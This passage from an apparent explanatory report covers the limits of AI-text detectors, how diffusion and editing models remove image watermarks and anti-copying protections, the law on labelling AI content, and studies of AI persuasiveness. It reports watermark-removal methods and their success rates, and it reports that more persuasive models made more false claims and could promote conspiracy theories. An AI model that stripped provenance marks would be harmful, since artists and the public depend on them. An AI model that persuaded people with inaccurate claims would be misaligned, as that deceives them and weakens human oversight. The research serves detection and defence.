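A month later, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that any remaining difference can be detected with enough text. If a detector sees several independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. If TV is the distance for a single sample, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², as it does for a diluted watermark.

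Suppose that dashes appear in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's, and that the two otherwise write identically. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2 for a single sentence. In 100 independent sentences, the model uses dashes in about 60 and the person in about 40, with a standard deviation of about 5 each. A detector that counts sentences with dashes will score the model's text higher than the person's about 99.8% of the time.

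The two results are compatible because TV depends on how much text the detector sees. In this example, TV is 0.2 for one sentence but about 0.96 for 100 sentences, which raises the limit set by Sadasivan and colleagues to 0.999.

The reply is more useful to a moderator who can read hundreds of posts from one account than to a teacher with one short essay. Sentences in an essay also depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this increases the amount of text needed for detection. Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing. A detector that easily tells a model's text from novelists' may still confuse it with the text of scientists writing carefully in a second language.

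### Tests of commercial detectors

Good detectors could not exist if the total variation distance between human and AI text had fallen very low for passages of ordinary length. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested several detectors at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each write a matching set.

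Pangram's lowest AUROC for any combination of model and type of writing was 0.998, compared with 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.96 for GPTZero. On medium and long passages, Pangram produced essentially no false positives or false negatives. It was also the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing more AI text.

The theorem also gives the minimum TV needed for a detector to reach a given AUROC. Pangram's lowest AUROC, 0.998 on short restaurant reviews, requires a TV of at least 0.93, so even there the human and AI texts in the test overlapped very little. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, scored between 0.40 and 0.78 on the same collection. Since Pangram could tell these texts apart, the older detector failed because of its age rather than a lack of differences to find.

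Epoch AI tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the detector versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 well-known authors, all from before 2022. The models wrote 297 passages from basic requests and another 297 imitating those authors.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
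|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors caught almost all the text that models wrote in their usual style, but they missed more when the models imitated human writing, especially in scientific writing. The false-positive rates of zero are also less precise than they look. Even if the 495 human passages were fully independent, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

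Detectors disagree more on real-world text. The 2025 study *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. GPTZero's labels differed for 118 of them, and nobody knows which detector was right. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article as AI.

### Why models still write differently

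Part of the explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after this stage, using continuations of similar length from the same human-written openings. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from the earlier versions. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

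Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption may therefore hold for the first stage of training, when models learn to predict human text. Post-training then moves their output away from human writing and towards the polished, regular style that raters prefer.

The low figures for the earlier versions don't prove that their TV is low, since the detectors may have been trained on less text of that kind. But Anand and colleagues also measured how much each text had in common with a large collection of writing from before 2023. By this measure, which doesn't depend on a detector, the post-trained models' writing was again less like human writing than the earlier versions' was.

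AI companies' models have recognisable writing styles. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Detectors thus depend more on models' tendency to write like assistants than on an inability to write like people. Epoch AI's results fit this, since the same models became harder to detect when asked to imitate an author. The defence could therefore weaken without any advance in general ability, for example if customers tire of the assistant style and developers train models to write more varied prose.

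### New models and old detectors

A detector can also fail because a new model writes differently from earlier ones. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

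A detector trained on rewrites from the same model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of them. A detector trained only on the company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, at 3.8%. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites could still be distinguished from human writing, since a detector trained on them caught 97.4%. The older detector missed most of them because it relied on the vocabulary of earlier versions, and Muse-Glimmer's vocabulary had changed.

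Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, which wrongly flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of the AI rewrites, and the miss rate was not significantly related to the models' release dates. When Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, it missed no ordinary AI text. The results probably differ because the rewritten abstracts were shorter, came from different models and kept the content of a human original. Pangram has since retired that version.

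Nakajima and Mizuno tested two ways to keep up with every model. Running all 23 of their detectors side by side caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Progress in AI also helps people detect AI text, whereas better CAPTCHA solvers did nothing for website owners. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, gave general-purpose models a text and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. Across 61 models, the correlation between accuracy and general ability was 0.94.

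The same skill threatens anonymous writers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public.

### Wrongly accused writers

Early detectors were much less reliable. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Some detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the essays looked more human and the rate fell to 11.6%.

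Current rates are far lower, but they may not hold for every group, such as students writing in a second language. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known authors, and Nakajima and Mizuno's came from a leading journal.

Small error rates also add up. If a university checks 240,000 honest essays a year, a false-positive rate of 0.02% produces 48 false flags and a rate of 4% produces 9,600. A student who submits several essays risks a false flag on each one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for single essays from before ChatGPT, and higher rates when all of an applicant's essays are counted together.

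A detector's flag is weaker evidence when AI essays are rare, just as a bot detector's flag is when few of a website's visitors are programs. In Schnell's example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. If 1% of essays come from AI, 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% if half do.

Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors flagged no original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a light AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct in the sense that AI had changed the text, but a student who was allowed to use AI to fix grammar could still be accused of cheating.

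An accusation can harm a student even if the university later drops it. Bergin (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, mostly for using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong. According to the radio station Y94 (2025), the university called the figures "substantially overstated" but acknowledged dismissing about a quarter of referrals. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. One final-year nursing student spent six months under investigation, with her results withheld, while she was applying for jobs.

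Many students who are never accused still worry that they will be. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three quarters of UK students who use AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. A company that sells student support commissioned the poll.

*Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes universities turning away from AI-text detectors. By contrast, Nakajima and Mizuno report that the AI conference NeurIPS used the detector Pangram in 2026 to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. If Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.02% on abstracts also holds for full papers, screening the roughly 970 submissions would produce less than one false flag on average. In that case, disputes over such rejections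 are more likely to be about how much AI help authors may have than about whether they had any.

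## Denoising and invisible marks on images

Image generators threaten hidden marks more directly than text models do, because developers train many of them to remove faint, random-looking patterns from pictures. A company may hide such a pattern in its generated images so that people can later check where they came from. An artist may hide one in a painting before posting it online, to stop others from training a model to copy the style. Either defence fails if an attacker can use a generator to rebuild the picture without the pattern.

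### Why a denoiser discards a hidden mark

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests several watermarks that store a 32-bit message. The watermarking software changes many pixels by tiny amounts, in a pattern that depends on the message. A detector then reads a message from the image and counts the bits that match the original. An unmarked image matches 16 bits on average, so the detector reports a watermark only when at least 23 match, which happens by chance in about 1% of unmarked images.

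The changes have to be small or people would see them. To anyone without the detector, they look much like the faint grain that a camera sensor adds.

A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into a plausible picture. It learns by predicting what a picture looked like before random noise was added. Over many examples, it learns what pictures usually look like, so when given a noisy patch of sky, it produces the smooth gradient that skies usually have. Skies don't usually have a watermark's pattern of slightly lighter and darker pixels, so the model leaves it out.

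In the method Zhao and colleagues call regeneration, added noise obscures the mark with larger random changes, and a generator then rebuilds the picture. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, which keeps what people notice but loses some fine detail, including part of the mark.

### A limit on every detector

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can work after regeneration, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. Let Δ be the size of the change that the watermark makes to the image, and σ the standard deviation of the added noise. If the generator compresses the image first, a factor L gives the largest share of the change that remains. The limit depends on the ratio

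d = LΔ/σ.

The best possible detector then has the same task as a person who sees a single number and must decide which of two bell curves it came from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, but one is centred on 0 (no mark) and the other on d (a mark). If the detector's false-positive rate is α, the share of marked images that it catches is at most

Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number from the first curve is below x.

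To keep its false-positive rate at 1%, the detector can flag an image only when its score is above 2.33. If the mark shifts the image by one standard deviation of the noise (d = 1), marked images score about 1 on average and exceed 2.33 only about 9% of the time.

| Size of the mark relative to the noise (d) | Most marked images a detector can catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
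| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

The generator's skill doesn't appear in the formula because the noise destroys the evidence, and the generator works only from the noisy version, so it can't bring the evidence back. A poor generator removes the mark as surely as a good one but returns a worse picture. In their theorem on quality, Zhao and colleagues prove that a generator that can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture can also restore a noisy copy of the marked one, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. Better generators therefore help an attacker by letting them add more noise and still get a good picture.

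The guarantee is limited because Δ measures the combined change over the whole image, while σ measures the noise at each point. A mark that changes 10,000 pixels by one brightness level each has a combined size of √10,000, or 100 levels. Without compression, reducing d to 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 100 levels at every pixel, on a scale of 256, which would hide most of the picture. A detector can combine faint evidence from many pixels, just as an AI-text detector works better on a longer passage. The theorem is therefore strongest when compression has already discarded much of the mark.

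Real detectors did worse than the theorem requires. Zhao and colleagues tested four pixel-level watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Regeneration removed three of them more than 99% of the time. The fourth, StegaStamp, survived until the team added a lot of noise. StegaStamp changes each pixel by roughly four times as much as RivaGAN, one of the marks that failed, and visibly blurs the image.

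### Marks that change the content

A semantic mark changes the content or layout of a picture instead of adding a faint pattern on top. The best-known example, Tree-Ring, places a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts each picture. This somewhat changes the picture the model produces. A user who asks for a tiger still gets a tiger, but its head may be at a different angle. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

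The limit barely constrains a semantic mark, because two different pictures of a tiger are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. At d = 5, the formula allows a detector to catch 99.6% of marked images, so the attacker has almost no guarantee of evading detection. Adding enough noise to bring d back to 1 would destroy much of the content the attacker wants to keep. Tree-Ring, one such mark, withstood the attacks by Zhao and colleagues, who recommended that research and industry move towards semantic marks.

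Semantic marks suit generated images much better than existing ones, because the mark becomes part of the picture and can change its layout. Zhao and colleagues describe it as somewhat visible. A company that generates images can usually accept this, since its customers never see the image that the unmarked system would have produced. But a painter can't let a watermark rearrange a finished painting, and a news photograph with an altered layout is no longer a faithful record.

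Marks that escape the limit may still be removable. *MarkCleaner* (2026) reports removing semantic marks with slight geometric changes, without altering the content as regeneration does. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for strong text watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues expected to extend to images.

### General-purpose models as removal tools

Until recently, people who wanted to remove image protections mostly used methods each built for one kind of protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary image-editing models could do the same job. The five models ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to the GPT-4o image generator (2025). The team gave each model a protected image and a short general instruction, with no extra training or information about the protection.

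The study has eight case studies, which cover six protection schemes. Four of the case studies each test one scheme:

- **UnGANable** alters photographs of faces so that a common kind of deepfake software can't reconstruct the person.
- **PRC** is a watermark that a generator builds into an image as it creates it.
- **VINE** is a watermark for images that already exist.
- **SIREN** coats an artist's images so that a model trained on them produces traceable pictures.

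The table shows the share of images that each scheme still protected, or that its detector still recognised, after the four open models processed them.

| Model | UnGANable | PRC | VINE | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 37% | 88% | 99% | 15% |
| SDXL | 36% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22% | 26% | 82% | 0.1% |
| FLUX | 24% | 26% | 88% | 2% |

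Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models remove more of the invisible marks. Every later model removed more than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all four schemes, though SDXL did so by less than one percentage point on UnGANable. The pattern does not hold among the later models, since SDXL removed more than FLUX in three of the four tests despite being older and having about half as many parameters.

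SDXL's pictures also strayed further from the originals, with roughly two to five times the squared error of FLUX's pictures in those three tests. The results therefore support the claim that newer models remove marks with less damage more strongly than the claim that each generation removes more marks. Zhao and colleagues' theorems would also suggest this, since noise removes the marks and the model's skill determines how good the picture looks afterwards.

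GPT-4o was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used it on images where the open models had failed. It added little against UnGANable, raising the share of faces that the deepfake software could reconstruct from 77.8% to 78.6%. It was far more effective against PRC. The team gave it the 100 images whose watermarks were clearest after FLUX had processed them, and the detector then found the watermark in only one. The paper reports that FLUX and GPT-4o together cut detection from 26% to 6%, but nearly all of the remaining 6% seem to be images that GPT-4o never processed.

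Some conditions favoured the attacker. The team tried eight instructions and reported the best for each scheme, but a real attacker without access to the detector might not know which works best. In the main UnGANable test, Stable Diffusion 3's success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the instruction. UnGANable was also a weak defence, since plain blurring defeated it as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

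### Comparison with specialised methods

The general models often removed the marks better than tools designed to do so. One of Zhao and colleagues' methods, which uses image-compression models, left 59% of SIREN's traces detectable at best, while FLUX left 2%. Against PRC, the figures were 31% and 26%.

The other four case studies make this comparison directly. Three involve Mist, a protection against style copying. Someone can copy an artist's style by training an image model on a small set of the artist's pictures until it can produce new pictures of the same kind. Mist adds faint changes to each picture that interfere with this training, so the resulting model produces distorted images or the wrong style. Artists can apply it without any AI company's cooperation.

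In one test, Pleimling and colleagues cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, trained a model on them, and used a classifier to identify the style of the model's output. Without cleaning, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of the images. This rose to 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised method that also needs a photograph of each protected picture, and to 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX. Even after cleaning with FLUX, Van Gogh was the first guess for only 4.1% of the images, so by this measure the copies were recognisable but far from perfect.

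The comparisons with two other specialised methods, Noisy Upscaling and LightShed, relied on human judges and pictures of cats. When asked which image in a pair better fitted the description of a cat, participants chose the one from the model trained on pictures cleaned with GPT-4o in 87% to 100% of pairs. But the studies were small, with 15 participants in one and six in the other. Participants also saw no significant difference between images from a model trained on unprotected pictures and images from one trained on uncleaned Mist-protected pictures, so it is unclear how much protection there was to remove in this test.

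The last case study compares how well the general models and UnMarker, a specialised watermark-removal method, remove Tree-Ring watermarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 96% of marked images after one version of UnMarker, 79% after FLUX and 68% after GPT-4o. When the team also allowed cropping, the detector caught 18% after UnMarker, compared with 56% after GPT-4o. Specialised methods are therefore not obsolete, but general models let people with no special skill remove watermarks.

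Tree-Ring's survival rate against GPT-4o supports Zhao and colleagues' recommendation of semantic marks. PRC is also added during generation rather than to finished pixels, but GPT-4o removed it from 99 of the 100 images it processed.

### Designing marks for capable denoisers

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protection that takes denoising models into account. UnGANable calculates its changes in many small steps, so the team ran SDXL after each step to steer the calculation towards changes that would survive denoising. They tested this on 17 images whose protection SDXL had previously removed, and the new protection survived on about three. A similar redesign of SIREN failed, with detection falling from 99% to zero.

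The calculations seem to have broken down. UnGANable's calculation normally improves with every step, but with the denoiser included it stopped improving after only four. This shows that one straightforward approach fails on two schemes. A different method might still work, but it would have to find changes that people can't see and that a model trained on ordinary pictures preserves.

Placing the mark in an image's low frequencies is more promising. Low frequencies are the gradual changes in brightness and colour across a picture, while high frequencies are fine details such as hair, grain and sharp edges. A generator that rebuilds a picture can invent new fine detail, but it has to keep the gradual changes or the picture will look wrong. VINE uses low frequencies, which may explain why 88% of its marks survived FLUX.

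However, VINE concentrates its mark near the borders of the image, and a very slight crop cut detection to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues blame the implementation rather than the idea, and recommend that designers look for low-frequency marks without this weakness. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a proposal from November, pairs semantic and non-semantic marks to defend against UnMarker. If each kind takes a different method to remove, an attacker has to damage the image more to get rid of both.

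### One chance to protect a picture

Once a picture is online, anyone may have saved a copy, and the artist can't add better protection to those copies, whereas a website can replace a broken CAPTCHA overnight and protect every account on the site. Pleimling and colleagues point out that the defender of an image therefore has only one chance, and that once somebody removes the protection, the image has no defence against later misuse.

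An attacker can also wait for better models. A picture that an artist protected in 2023 has to withstand the models of 2026 and of every later year in which someone might want to copy the style. Passing a test against the best model available at publication is weak evidence that the protection will last. SIREN's designers showed that it survived the removal methods they tested, but a general-purpose model defeated it within about a year.

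How long a mark needs to last depends on its purpose. A watermark on a fake news photograph may be most useful in the first few days, while people are deciding whether to believe the photograph. Protection against style copying may need to last for decades, because a style can be worth copying for that long. A company can also improve its detector to find old watermarks that an earlier version missed, provided that some trace remains. Protection against style copying has no detector to improve, so it depends entirely on the changes made to the picture.

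### SynthID and signed records

Google introduced SynthID for images in 2023, before the version for text. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a finished picture, and another looks for it. Google designed the mark to survive common edits such as cropping, filters and compression.

SynthID for images is a pixel-level mark, so Zhao and colleagues' limit applies to it in principle. The amount of noise needed to remove the mark and the resulting damage to the picture depend on the mark's strength. Pleimling and colleagues didn't test SynthID, and their removal rates for other schemes may not apply to it.

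A provenance signature is a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera, editing program or generator attaches the record to the file, along with a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. If someone then changes the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches.

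Skill at producing pictures doesn't help anyone forge a C2PA record, as long as the digital signature remains secure. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. A missing record proves little, since most pictures never had one. C2PA is therefore more useful to a photographer who wants to prove that a picture is genuine than to a viewer who suspects that one is AI-generated.

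### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the images, audio, video and text their AI systems generate, in a form that software can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

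The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. It acknowledges that in most cases no single technique is good enough, and asks for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. By 2 February 2027, companies must also make it easier to check for one another's watermarks.

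The code is unusually specific about robustness. Marks must survive ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. VINE in its current form would probably fail on cropping alone. Companies must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal, and the code lists regeneration as a threat.

The code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against internal ones, and they choose which attacks count as plausible. A company could get a flattering result by testing against an old generator, much as designers of text watermarks have done with old paraphrasers. The code's main safeguard against this is a requirement to test regularly and keep up with the state of the art.

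An image can lose both its signed record and its watermark. A screenshot removes the record but usually leaves the watermark. Regenerating the image can remove the watermark and produce a new file without the record. A commercial service that follows the code should add its own marks when it regenerates an image, so the picture will still be labelled as AI-made. An open model on a private computer may add none. In both cases the artist's protection is lost, and new marks do not restore it.

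DLA Piper points to an exception to the duty for AI tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material, but finds that the code doesn't define the exception's limits precisely. A tool that cleans up grainy photographs might be exempt, even though removing grain can also remove a watermark.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. Companies that sign the part for AI providers agree not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. That rules out a product sold as a watermark remover, but probably not a general image editor that can also remove watermarks.

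China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a compliant picture can still lose its hidden label when someone takes a screenshot. The measures rely more on banning people from maliciously removing or forging labels and from providing tools to do so.

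California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. It requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. This is the strongest wording of the three, but if general-purpose models can remove every available mark, a company could use the feasibility qualification to argue that it need not provide anything more durable. From 2027, the Californian rules also prohibit large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from uploaded files. This addresses a common way that signed records are lost, but it does not prevent people from removing marks by regenerating the image.

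## How persuasive AI systems are, and whether size makes them more so

The strength of human review depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are and whether each generation is more persuasive than the last. Most of the evidence comes from studies of the public's political opinions rather than studies of people who oversee AI, because researchers can recruit thousands of members of the public and ask each about a policy. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford is the first author of four large studies, three of them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

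### Measuring persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants say how far they agree with a statement about policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random, some to an AI system that argues for the statement and the rest to a control group that chats about a neutral subject. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is

average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

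If the two groups' average ratings are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Ratings can drift when people spend ten minutes thinking, whoever they talk to. Subtracting the control group's average cancels out this drift because it affects both groups. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group agreed with the statement much more from the start.

An effect of 8 points is an average, so everyone could have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten could have moved by 80 while the rest stayed put. It doesn't mean that 8% of participants changed sides. Some studies count supporters of a policy instead, and their figures aren't comparable with these.

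Detecting small differences between models takes very large samples. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people talk to each of two models. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points, which is too large to reliably detect a difference of a point or two between the models. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces the noise, but comparing many models still takes tens of thousands of participants.

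### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In spring 2024, the researchers asked 25,982 American adults for their views on one of ten policy issues. Some had first read a message of about 200 words, written either by a person or by one of 24 models, which produced a total of 720 messages. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best available. The researchers gave the 22 open models identical training in following instructions, so that they differed mainly in size.

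A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so the gain from replacing a model of size N₁ with one of size N₂ is

1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁).

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.9 points more persuasive. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore increases persuasiveness as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the messages written by humans.

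Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the persuasiveness of messages may soon reach a ceiling. They base this on an S-shaped curve, which fitted the data slightly better than the logarithm did. The curve predicts that a model ten times larger than the leading models, which they assumed to have 300 billion parameters, would gain less than one point. A power law, which fitted slightly worse, allows future models to gain up to 5 points. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much firmer than the evidence for a nearby ceiling.

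The most likely explanation for the pattern is that size mostly helped models write a coherent argument at all. The team scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on the subject and argued for the correct side. Small models often failed at this, while the leading models already had perfect scores. After adjusting for these scores, the team found no significant link between size and persuasion. However, they hadn't designed the experiment to test this explanation.

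### Conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied conversations because a single message gives a model no chance to answer objections. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. A written message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more.

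The table compares ways of making a model more persuasive in conversation. Computing power here means the amount used in a model's initial training.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
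| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to post-training. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain as much. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the effect of computing power was too small to distinguish from zero.

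Researchers trained a second model to predict how much each candidate reply would change someone's mind, then used its predictions to pick the most persuasive one. This made a small open model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to stop people from obtaining persuasive AI.

The model was more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when given any of seven other strategies. Two approaches from psychology, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (using personal stories and sympathetic listening), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

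That instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took the model's side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but it made the other three models tested slightly more persuasive.

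Chen and colleagues also compared AI with real campaign advertising. Conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The researchers attribute the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability, but their own rankings don't fit this explanation well. Grok 4 ranked last for persuasiveness overall, although it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a demanding academic test.

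### Persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* study, the number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how much it changed opinions. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims accurate, and the team compared the software's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

More persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling the March version to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or almost seven, would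 be inaccurate. In the average condition, systems made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the team told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Greater size doesn't necessarily bring the trade-off either, since larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones with the same post-training.

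False claims matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but they were far worse at raising it when instructed to use only accurate information. The two studies are probably compatible, because an advocate can find facts to support either side of most policy questions but few to support a conspiracy theory. An accuracy rule should therefore give some protection against false conclusions, provided the model obeys it, but much less against one-sided ones.

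### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026 researchers were testing whether AI could out-persuade people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

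| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other leads come from a wider or separate pool of data, so the two columns don't add up to the same total in every row.

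For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

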